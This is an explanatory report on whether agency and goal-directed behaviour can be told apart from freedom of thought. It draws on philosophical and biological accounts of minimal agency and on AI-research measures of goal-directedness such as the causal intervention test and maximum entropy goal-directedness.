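# Agency and Freedom of Thought: Can Goal-Directed Behaviour Be Told Apart from Free, Unbounded Thinking?

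## What do agency, free will and freedom of thought mean?

Agency is a system's capacity to act on its surroundings for goals or norms that are in some sense its own. Freedom of thought is a mind's capacity to have coherent thoughts that no stimulus, task or fixed stock of ideas determines in advance. Free will is the kind of control over one's own choices that involves real alternatives. Adult humans at least appear to have all three and mostly use them together, so people rarely need to distinguish them in everyday speech. Philosophers, biologists and people who build artificial systems need to distinguish them because they deal with things that seem to have one but lack the others.

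Five cases help to keep the terms apart:

- A thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off again when the room is warm.
- A bacterium swims up a sugar gradient. It moves in straight runs broken by random turns, and the runs last longer while the sugar is getting stronger, so on the whole it drifts towards the source.
- A woman on a train daydreams. Her thoughts go from her grandmother's kitchen to whether fish sleep to half of an old tune. Nothing in the carriage prompts them and she is not trying to work anything out.
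- Two friends talk. One asks how the weekend was, and the other replies that she has decided to learn the cello. The question invited an answer but did not settle on that one.
- A language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, receives the question why the sky is blue and produces a paragraph about the scattering of sunlight.

### Agency and goal-directed behaviour

In the widest sense, an agent is anything that affects something else, as acid affects metal. Philosophers usually use the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who tied agency to intentional action, and intentional action to acting for a reason. On their view, if someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event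 was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

Davidson added a causal theory, in which a movement is an intentional action when the right mental states (desires, beliefs, intentions) cause it in the right way. His example of a climber shows why the last condition is needed. The climber intends to loosen his grip to rid himself of the man hanging on his rope, and the intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His mental state caused the movement he intended, but he did not loosen his grip intentionally.

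By this standard the bacterium is not an agent, unless we attribute beliefs about sugar to it. Many philosophers and biologists find that too strict. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a "minimal agency" for any unified entity that is distinct from its surroundings and does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. They included bacteria because a bacterium's metabolism works to keep it in existence. The two accounts are compatible if the causal theory covers only intentional agency, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency points out that it can be read this way, which leaves room for simpler kinds.

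Goal-directed behaviour requires less than either. It is behaviour that tends towards an outcome and adjusts when something blocks the way. The thermostat just about qualifies, since it runs the heating for longer when a window is open. But it has only that one response, and it will keep signalling for heat even if the boiler is broken.

Some writers prefer not to draw a line between agents and non-agents. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give each system a profile across seven capacities: representing its surroundings and itself, having goals, assigning expected values to its possible actions, deciding, planning and monitoring itself, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, and the thermostat belongs near it. A sponge larva, which swims towards light,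 dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, has a low but real profile. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents to some degree. A grain of sand in the current might follow the same path as the larva, but it has none of these capacities.

The profile is a sensible way to avoid arguing over a word, but it does less to explain when a goal is the system's *own*. The householder sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and a far more capable machine could score well on planning and learning even if someone else supplied all its final goals.

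### Free will, determinism and chance

Free will is a matter of control over one's actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), most early modern philosophers agreed that this control has two aspects, the freedom to do otherwise and the power of self-determination. A person can have agency without free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the example of a person in the grip of a psychosis, who may do exactly what she wants without obstruction. She acts for reasons, but hardly of her own free will.

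The traditional worry about free will concerns determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Many of them think a choice is free if it comes from the person's own wants and reasons, even if earlier causes fixed these. Incompatibilists hold that determinism would rule out free will, because a person whose every act followed from the distant past could never do otherwise, or at least would not be the ultimate source of what she did.

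Determinism is a claim about what the laws of nature fix, not about what anyone can predict. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace encouraged people to confuse the two when he described determinism through an imaginary intelligence that knows every force and position and so foresees everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats determinism and predictability as logically unconnected for any finite predictor, so a deterministic world may be unpredictable to everyone inside it, and parts of an undetermined world may be quite easy to predict.

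Three ways of producing heads and tails illustrate this. The first is an ordinary coin toss. If classical mechanics fully describes the toss, the speed, spin and height of the throw determine how the coin lands. The thrower cannot measure these well enough to predict the result, so for her the odds are even. There is disagreement about whether the coin also has a real, physical chance of one half in that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* leaves the question unsettled.

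Now take a chaotic process, one in which tiny differences at the start grow quickly. Mathematicians have a toy version, the baker's transformation. Picture a point in a square of dough with sides of length 1. At each step the baker stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts off the right half and stacks it on top of the left. Write the point's horizontal position in binary:

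p = 0.p₁p₂p₃…

Each step deletes the leading digit, so 0.p₁p₂p₃… becomes 0.p₂p₃p₄…, and the point lies in the left half when the leading digit is 0 and in the right half when it is 1. A record of "left" and "right" over time therefore lists the digits of the starting position. For almost every starting position, that record has the same statistics as a run of fair coin tosses, even though the rule is deterministic. Someone who knows only the first ten digits can predict the first ten readings but can do no better than guessing on the eleventh.

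A seeded random-number generator starts from a number, the seed, which is often derived from the computer's clock, and applies a fixed rule to produce a long string of digits. One popular generator, the Mersenne twister, produces 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 outputs before its sequence repeats. The string can look patternless to someone without the seed, but anyone who has the seed and the rule can reproduce every digit.

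Randomness here means variation that the process under study does not fix, whether the source is fundamental chance or only something an observer cannot predict. A simulation that draws on a seeded generator has randomness in this sense, because the simulation itself does not fix the numbers. (Specialists often reserve the word for disorder in a sequence and use "chance" for the process behind it. A fair coin may, by chance, land heads more than 700 times in 1,000, but a sequence that lopsided has too much pattern to count as random in their sense.) Randomness does not amount to freedom, since the bacterium's turns are also unpredictable.

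### Freedom of thought, and three meanings of "unbounded"

In this report, freedom of thought means a capacity, though it is also the name of a legal right that human rights treaties protect alongside freedom of conscience and religion. A prisoner whose government forbids his opinions still has the capacity, and a thermostat lacks it even in a country that protects the right.

People often describe free thought as "unbounded", and the word can mean at least three things.

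It can mean *unlimited in range*. English has no longest sentence, since anyone can make a sentence longer by putting "she said that" in front of it. But unlimited range isn't enough to make something a free thinker. A very short program can write out the whole numbers in binary (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) and, given enough time and memory, will never run out of new numerals.

Free thought can mean thought that is not tied to a stimulus. Nothing in the railway carriage prompted the woman's thought of the grandmother's kitchen. Whether a thought without an outside trigger is also uncaused is a separate, disputed question; presumably something in her brain led from the kitchen to the fish. On its own, independence from a stimulus is also easy to meet. When a coin is tossed, no cue in the room selects heads over tails, but the coin has only two possible outcomes.

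Free thinking can also mean thinking that does *not serve a goal*. A daydream is free in this sense. A mathematician lying in the bath trying to find a proof is not, because she wants the proof. Her thinking is still unbounded in range and free of stimulus, since no list limits the ideas she might have and no stimulus prompts the next one.

The definition of freedom of thought leaves out goals because of cases like the mathematician's. If free thought had to be goalless, it would exclude the pursuit of goals by definition, and there would be nothing left to investigate. Freedom of thought therefore means range and independence of stimulus, whether or not the thinking serves a goal. A task may set the goal, as long as it does not dictate the thoughts. "Unbounded" on its own refers only to range.

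The thoughts must also make sense. A program that strings dictionary words together at random has enormous range and runs without a stimulus, but it produces gibberish. Nobody could have derived the reply about the cello from the question, yet the friend who asked can easily see why it is an answer.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An ordinary program then picks one. It may take the most probable token, but more often it makes a random draw weighted by the probabilities, typically with numbers from a seeded generator. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the cycle repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. A paragraph on why the sky is blue takes a hundred or so of these steps, and the model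 only extends the text throughout. To turn it into an agentic system, engineers run the model in a loop with tools and a memory. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out, perhaps by searching the web, running some code or sending an email. The software then adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

Chai and Railton note that people still specify most of these systems' final goals, while the systems work out sub-goals and plans. In a driverless car, for example, the passenger chooses the destination and the car finds the route.

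### Does either capacity require the other?

At first glance the five cases sort like this:

| Case | Goal-directed behaviour | Agency | Freedom of thought | Free will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No, on most accounts | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes if minimal agency is enough | No | No |
| Daydreamer | None evident | Has it, is not obviously using it | Yes | Has it if people do, but is choosing nothing |
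| Person in conversation | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people have it |
| Language model answering a question | Unclear | Doubtful, less so once it has tools | Disputed: huge range, but it answers a prompt | Doubtful |

The bacterium and the daydreamer look like clean opposites, goals without thoughts and thoughts without goals. Neither is quite as clean as it looks.

The bacterium shows agency without free thought only if minimal agency is agency. Davidson would not have accepted that it is. He held that the beliefs and desires behind intentional action require linguistic competence, so only human beings have them. If he was right, anything capable of intentional action already has language, the ability that shows free thought most clearly, and agency and free thought are much more closely related than the example of the bacterium would suggest.

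The daydreamer is still an agent, even though she is not acting at the moment, because she will pick up her bag and get off when the train stops. Her case suggests that a person can think freely without pursuing a goal at that moment, but it does not show that a mind with no capacity for agency could think freely. Showing that would require a thinker with no goals of its own. Language models are interesting partly because, if they think, they may be the closest thing to such a thinker that anyone has built.

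The question is whether anything that acts for goals of its own must also be able to think freely, and whether the reverse is true. If the answer to both is no, agency and freedom of thought are independent capacities, which human beings happen to have together.

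## What makes a living thing an agent?

On most views, a bacterium has no beliefs or desires, so anyone who calls it an agent needs a definition that doesn't require them. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for minimal agency. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be the active source of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity by its own norms (normativity). They hold that an agent needs all three and nothing more.

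### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent requires individuality, meaning a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. A cell has one, since its own chemistry builds and repairs the membrane around it. An observer can draw a boundary around almost anything, for example by grouping a desk, a lamp and a computer as a "workplace" because it is useful to do so. A clock holds together physically, but what belongs to it as a clock still depends on someone who wants to know the time. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if agents didn't have their own boundaries, the definition would lead to a regress, because an observer would have to mark out each agent, something else would have to mark out the observer, and so on. This is a good argument that some agents must mark themselves off, but it is less clear why all of them must, since the regress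 stops as soon as one does.

Interactional asymmetry separates what a system does from what happens to it. Energy use doesn't always reveal this difference. A cell uses energy when it pumps ions through its membrane and none when water seeps in by osmosis, but gliding is something a bird does even though the wind supplies nearly all the energy. The difference is also hard to detect with statistical measures of whether the system influences its environment or the reverse, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it go through almost the same physical process, apart from a split second at the edge.

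Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than causation, which they call modulation. Write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions under which the two affect each other. Two equations describe how they change together:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

So far neither side is special. The asymmetry comes from a further equation that holds only for a limited stretch of time:

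Δp = H(S)

Here p is some part of Q. The system's own state changes the conditions of the interaction, which the environment typically does not do. Before the dive, the diver interacts with solid ground. A few muscle movements (changes in S) replace the ground with free fall (a change in p), and gravity pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has some choice about whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable, so we can't tell who is acting from the equations alone.

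The tremors of Parkinson's disease show why the definition also needs normativity. The patient is an individual and her body produces the movements, but they aren't guided by any goal or norm of hers. A norm in this sense is something a system can fail to meet, as a bacterium does when it swims the wrong way. The law of gravity isn't such a norm, because planets can't fail to obey it. A system's norms can also be met without the system acting. When a cat pulls her kitten close to warm it, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standards, but the cat does the warming.

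### The bacterium and the thermostat

The bacterium's swimming starts at a receptor, a molecule that spans the membrane. When sugar binds to the outer end, the whole molecule changes shape, and the inner end sets off a chain of chemical signals inside the cell. The sugar itself doesn't have to cross the membrane. The signals alter how often the flagella, the rotating filaments that drive the cell, change their direction of rotation. Such a change can end a straight run and turn the cell in a new direction. The cell turns less often when the sugar around it increases as it moves, not simply when there is a lot of sugar.

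A cell swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It has individuality because its metabolism builds it, including its membrane. It changes its rate of turning, the p in the equations, from within. The sugar feeds the metabolism that keeps the cell alive, so swimming towards it is a success for the cell whether or not anyone is watching. This shows only that the cell is an agent in its swimming, because the full definition makes a system an agent *for a particular coupling* with its environment. The cell is not an agent with respect to the water that seeps through its membrane, even when the seepage benefits it.

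Barandiaran and colleagues specify that the swimming in their example depends on metabolism. This detail matters because if the pathway from receptor to flagella worked the same way whatever the state of the rest of the cell, the swimming would look like a reflex, and they leave open how to treat reflexes. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, cite evidence that the cell's metabolic state constantly modulates the pathway, so the same stimulus can lead to different swimming. The pathway also responds to acidity, temperature and the concentration of dissolved substances. Potter and Mitchell argue that it looks like a simple chain of causes mainly because experimenters hold the metabolism constant while they study it.

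The thermostat does surprisingly well on asymmetry. Its state switches the boiler on and off, which changes how the room warms up, and one could write this in the form of the equations. But it fails on individuality, because somebody has to decide whether "the thermostat" includes the wiring or the boiler, and its parts don't keep one another in existence. A temperature sensor remains a temperature sensor when removed from the thermostat, while a process cut off from the rest of a cell's metabolism tends to run down.

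The thermostat also fails on normativity, because 20 degrees is the householder's norm. If the room drops to 5 degrees, the householder shivers but the thermostat is unharmed. *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* also groups thermostats with stones and tables, as things that show "mere behavior at best", but it appeals to clear cases. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude thermostats because, in their view, an agent has to benefit or suffer from what it does, in a way that affects whether it can carry on.

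### How an organism gets norms of its own

The normativity condition rests on the idea that an organism, unlike a rock, lasts only as long as its metabolism keeps working. It constantly replaces its molecules while keeping the same pattern of activity, in which each reaction depends on the products of other reactions, such as catalysts and the membrane that keeps the ingredients together. These products also act as constraints, channelling the reactions that replace them. Because the organism falls apart if this activity stops, some conditions help to keep it going and others threaten it, and its own organisation determines which are which. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

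A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, by melting the wax that feeds it. The definition excludes the flame because an agent must also be *adaptive*, meaning that it changes how it interacts with its environment in ways that help to maintain the agent. A bacterium does this by turning more often when the sugar thins out, but a flame does nothing different when the wax runs low.

One can accept all this and still doubt that it produces a norm. A cell will die without food, but it takes a further step to conclude that the cell *ought* to find food. Barandiaran and colleagues take that step without much argument. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda accepts that talk of agency has normative implications and holds that they need a naturalistic basis to be scientifically legitimate. Fulda requires any such account to find a place for agency among causes and to show that agency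 is indispensable in explanation. Self-maintenance meets the first requirement better than the second. It gives a real sense in which things can go well or badly for a cell but not for a thermostat, although "ought" is rather a strong word for it.

Metabolism is the clearest example, but Barandiaran and colleagues allow that habits, or patterns of activity in a brain, might also sustain themselves and have their own norms, which leaves room for agents that are not alive. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) later traced a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, along which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

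### Potter and Mitchell's eight criteria

Potter and Mitchell defend a stronger claim, that the organism *as a whole* causes what it does. They see three threats to this claim: the environment might control the organism's behaviour, some part inside the organism might cause all of that behaviour, or the real causes might all be at the level of particles and fields. They propose eight criteria that together are meant to answer these threats, and they treat each criterion as a matter of degree.

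1. *Thermodynamic autonomy.* A physical boundary separates the system from its surroundings, and the system stays out of equilibrium with them. This excludes a body of gas in the open air, since outside forces pass straight through it.
2. *Persistence.* The system lasts long enough to have effects as one thing. This excludes a chance arrangement of molecules that is gone a moment later.
3. *Endogenous activity.* The system is active from within and uses outside signals to adjust what it is already doing. This excludes a machine that waits for a stimulus and then responds, as well as a rock, which persists but does nothing.
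4. *Holistic integration.* The parts depend on one another so thoroughly that no part can take the credit for what the whole does. This excludes a device whose behaviour comes from separate mechanisms working in series.
5. *Low-level indeterminacy.* The complete microscopic state of the system does not fix what it does next. This excludes every system in a deterministic world.
6. *Multiple realisability.* Many different microscopic arrangements amount to the same higher-level pattern and have the same effect. This excludes systems in which the outcome depends on each microscopic detail.
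7. *Historicity.* Evolution or learning has shaped the system, so that there is an answer to why it responds as it does. This excludes a billiard ball, whose physical properties are all the answer there is.
8. *Agent-level normativity.* Things are good or bad for the whole system. This excludes a single neuron in an animal's brain, which has no rewards or punishments of its own.

Much of the case against the idea that only particles are causes rests on multiple realisability, the fact that the same pattern can occur in different microscopic versions. A neuron fires when the signals reaching it within a short period push its electrical charge past a threshold. In many neurons, the exact timing of each signal makes no difference. Suppose a pattern of incoming signals, A, makes the neuron fire, and A can occur as A′, A″ or A‴. If A occurred as A′, the neuron would still have fired had A″ occurred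 instead, but not if A had not occurred at all. Potter and Mitchell conclude that A is the cause because it makes the difference to whether the neuron fires. Their conclusion assumes that a cause is whatever the effect would not have happened without. Someone who thinks causation is physical pushing can reply that A′ did the pushing on this occasion.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* that holistic integration is not enough to give the whole any causal power beyond that of its interacting parts. This seems right about integration alone. Integration shows that no *single* part of the bacterium explains its swimming, but the parts together might still explain it. Potter and Mitchell also need indeterminacy and multiple realisability to show that the whole has causal power of its own. Indeterminacy is the most demanding criterion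 on the list, because it makes the existence of agents depend on a question in physics. Whether chance at that level could also contribute to freedom is a separate question. Barandiaran and colleagues do not require indeterminacy.

The two accounts also differ over where norms come from. For Barandiaran and colleagues, sugar is good for the bacterium because of how the cell maintains itself now. For Potter and Mitchell, sugar means something good to the cell because the cell inherited a disposition to swim towards it from ancestors that survived by doing so. If chemists assembled a bacterium from scratch, identical to a natural one in every molecule, it would be an agent straight away by the 2009 definition, but it would have no ancestry to give its responses meaning. A salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies is a harder case for Barandiaran and colleagues, because its ancestry explains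 the journey but the journey doesn't maintain the salmon. They could appeal to norms in the salmon's nervous system, but would then have to show that these norms sustain themselves.

Potter and Mitchell think that free will requires the kind of agency the eight criteria describe, as well as the ability to reason about one's own reasons.

### Tomasello's grades of agency

The psychologist Michael Tomasello starts from the control of behaviour rather than metabolism. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he argues that organisms can't be adapted in advance to every situation they might meet, so some have evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to reach them in the present situation, and monitor how well their behaviour is working. He sorts the agency of human ancestors into four grades: goal-directed in early vertebrates, intentional in early mammals,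 rational in early apes, and shared in the first humans.

Tomasello intends this ladder for psychological agents, so the bacterium is not on it. The thermostat has a target and a sensor, as feedback control requires, but it has only one response and so nothing to decide. Tomasello's account and the 2009 definition can therefore both exclude the thermostat, but for different reasons. They might give different results for a machine that chose flexibly between ways of reaching its goals, because it might pass a test based on control and still do nothing to produce or maintain itself.

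### Doubts about agency in biology

Part of the disagreement is over what "agent" means. In the weakest sense, an agent is anything whose behaviour has its immediate cause inside it, such as a beating heart or a dividing cell. Textbooks on artificial intelligence use a somewhat stricter definition. Barandiaran and colleagues quote one that counts anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes thermostats and nearly every organism. Economists call something a rational agent if its choices are consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a single goal. Philosophers of action usually require beliefs, desires and intentions, which excludes bacteria.

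None of these senses distinguishes whole organisms from their parts or from artefacts. This is presumably why biologists who want to say something distinctive about organisms add a requirement such as self-maintenance.

The reason for calling an organism an agent also matters. A biologist may say that a rat kills a deformed pup because she doesn't want to waste food on it. This can be a convenient way to explain why evolution favoured the behaviour, even if the rat has no such thought. The usefulness of this shorthand is not evidence that the rat, let alone a bacterium, has the properties of an agent.

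Some critics want biologists to drop the idea. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, argues that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour, and that extending it to all life risks crediting every organism with a hidden self-awareness (reported in Quanta Magazine, 2026). *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* disputes the claim that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, calling that claim "theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology".

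That is a serious objection to anyone who makes the claim, but the accounts above don't depend on that claim. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the kind of organisation that produces agency, and Potter and Mitchell explain an organism's goals *by* natural selection. These accounts are open to criticism under Fulda's test of indispensability, because a full account of receptors, signals and selection may explain everything about how the bacterium swims, with no need to call it an agent.

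Potter thinks that others in biology have taken the idea too far. Some, notably the philosopher Denis Walsh, hold that an embryo controls its own development. They point out that embryos compensate for damage, sometimes even after being split in half, and that some animals develop into different forms to suit different conditions. Because the embryo adjusts as a whole, in ways that tend to help it survive, they conclude that it is pursuing a goal.

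Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, rejects this conclusion both as a literal claim and as a useful way of speaking. Potter argues that the literal claim lacks evidence. Parts and wholes influence each other in all complex systems, including lifeless ones, so integration doesn't show that anything is in control. Development seems purposeful because people look mainly at cases where it turns out well, and the impression fades once they include neutral and harmful outcomes. As a way of speaking, the idea offers no distinctive explanation and can't support the larger conclusion some draw from it, that organisms steer evolution through their own development.

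Potter still holds that organisms are agents of their *behaviour*, but his argument about embryos makes the bacterium a harder case than it first appeared. Its swimming is also an integrated process that usually turns out well, so a critic could ask what it adds to say that the cell controls it. The best available answer is that the cell continually adjusts its swimming to its metabolic state and to changes in its surroundings. But embryos adjust to their circumstances too, so the two differ in degree at most.

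### Agency without thought

Even if the bacterium meets the criteria, we can infer very little from them about what goes on inside it. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the sugar gradient does not exist as a feature of space from the bacterium's point of view, because the cell has no access to its own movements through space. It has access only to one quantity, which varies with what its flagella are doing. For Potter and Mitchell, the sugar means something good to the cell, but in an organism this simple the meaning is a link between the signal and a response that worked for its ancestors. The cell need not be able to combine that meaning with any other.

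None of the three conditions or eight criteria sets a minimum for how many different things an agent can think. Tomasello's rational agents presumably do think, but feedback control itself does not require any particular range of thoughts. Endogenous activity comes closest to freedom of thought, since it requires some independence from stimuli. Potter and Mitchell illustrate it both with people who sit alone with their thoughts and with the nerve circuits that spontaneously generate the rhythms of walking, swimming and flying. Those circuits produce the same few patterns again and again. A creature that never had a thought could meet every one of the criteria with a repertoire that small.

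## How can goal-directed behaviour be defined and measured in any system?

Most of the criteria for agency in living things depend on metabolism, ancestry or physical indeterminacy, which are hard to look for in a computer program. Goal-directed behaviour is a weaker notion than agency, so it should be possible to define it for anything that behaves. Researchers in artificial intelligence have done much of the recent work on such definitions because they want to know whether their systems pursue goals. They usually illustrate the definitions with the example of a mouse looking for cheese.

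### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the system's physical properties, as an engineer does when calculating whether a beam will hold. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes the system will work as its designer intended, and so can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing anything about its circuits. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as having beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer to capture the queen she has just left undefended, a move she could never have worked out from the computer's circuits.

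For Dennett, a system has goals to the extent that treating it as having them is useful for predicting its behaviour. Nothing in particular has to be going on inside it. The thermostat has a goal in this sense, but only just, since "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts very little that we couldn't predict from knowing how the switch works. (The philosopher Christian List builds an argument for free will on the same stance.)

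Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that the stance only helps if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. The chess player knows that programmers design chess computers to win, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a neural network with a trillion parameters. We can't assume that our ideas about human goals apply to such a network, because that is what we wanted to find out. The stance may still be a good definition, since a system could have goals in Dennett's sense before anyone knew what they were. But it is a poor method for discovering unfamiliar goals, because an observer would have to try one possible goal after another until one fitted the behaviour, and any behaviour fits some goal.

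### The triviality problem

Economists and AI researchers often represent a goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better outcomes. A system pursues the goal if it acts to make that number, or its average when chance is involved, as high as possible.

Now take any system whatever and write h* for the complete history of what it did. Define a utility function over possible histories h:

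U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The system scored 1, the highest possible score, so it maximised U. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It perfectly maximises a function that rewards it for twitching exactly as it does. An even simpler function assigns 0 to every outcome, which makes every behaviour optimal because none can do better than any other. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this second result to work from 1998 and 2000 on inferring a system's goals from its behaviour.

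The problem became important in a debate about advanced AI. Some people had argued that a sufficiently capable system would avoid certain kinds of inconsistent choice, and so would behave as if it were maximising a utility function, and would therefore be goal-directed. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that the last step fails, because every behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complex than he did.

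A utility function can be fitted to any behaviour only if we put few limits on what the function may depend on. Imagine a man who keeps paying a penny to move from room A to room B, another to move from B to C, and another to move from C back to A. If his utility depends only on which room he is in and how much money he has, no function fits, because B would have to be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C. If it can depend on the whole history, a function that gives higher utility to going round fits his behaviour. So saying that a system maximises a utility function can rule out some behaviour, provided we say in advance what the function may depend on.

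The made-up function U also fails Dennett's standard. Nobody could write U without first seeing everything the system did, so it predicts nothing. A useful definition has to exclude functions like this, for example by penalising complicated functions, restricting what a function can refer to, or considering what the system would have done in other circumstances.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

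*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. (A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who looked only at what actually happens might conclude that the rock had the goal of stopping the water.

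Their worked example is a mouse on ice. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese should choose right. Now make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The two figures swap, and the mouse should choose left in order to slide right. If the mouse switches once it has had enough trials to learn about the change, that is good evidence that it was choosing right *because* of where this led. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would go on turning right.

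The test can also separate what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, for instance by giving the mouse cheese wherever it is. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such interventions correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, which is not true of real mice.

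The thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch on the cooling whenever the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat most game-playing programs the same way, because the policy is fixed after training, but training on a different game would have produced a different policy.

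The bacterium may not do much better. Suppose a chemist adds a substance that binds to the sugar receptor but can't feed the cell. The cell would presumably keep swimming towards it, at least until its metabolic state altered the pathway. Much of the bacterium's goal-directedness may therefore come from natural selection and not from the cell's present self-maintenance.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

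The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, but MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

In the simplest example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse sees the cheese and moves one way or the other. The candidate goal gives a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

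To say that the mouse wants cheese is not to say how good it is at getting it, so MacDermott and colleagues derive a whole family of predictions from the goal, one for each level of success the mouse might have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it on average. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name. The most random policy is the right choice because any other would build in further assumptions about the mouse. In this example the policies have the form

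π′(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β = 0 gives a coin toss, a large β gives a mouse that nearly always gets the cheese, and a negative β gives one that tends to avoid it.

They then score each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, averaged over the mouse's behaviour, and subtract the score for guessing at random. MEG is the best result that any prediction in the family achieves:

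MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, E is the average over what that policy does, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the option the system takes, s is what it observes beforehand, and n is the number of options.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is the one that also gives 80%, for which β = ln 2. Its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln ½, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Other mice come out as follows:

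| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 (ln 2) |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score drops steeply as soon as the mouse makes mistakes. But a mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

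The measure deals with the triviality problem by restricting what the utility function can refer to. A mouse that always goes left is completely predictable, and a utility function that rewards going left would give it the full 0.69. But it gets the cheese only half the time, and no level of desire for cheese predicts its moves better than a coin toss, so its MEG with respect to *cheese* is 0. MacDermott and colleagues therefore usually define the utility function only over things the system's actions affect, not the actions themselves. Otherwise, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score. For the same reason, they say, scoring a language model on how directed it is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

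They also tried the measure on a small grid where a simulated agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. The score fell towards 0 as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, even though the agent still acted optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. When they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high with the larger goal. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a utility function that rewarded only those squares.

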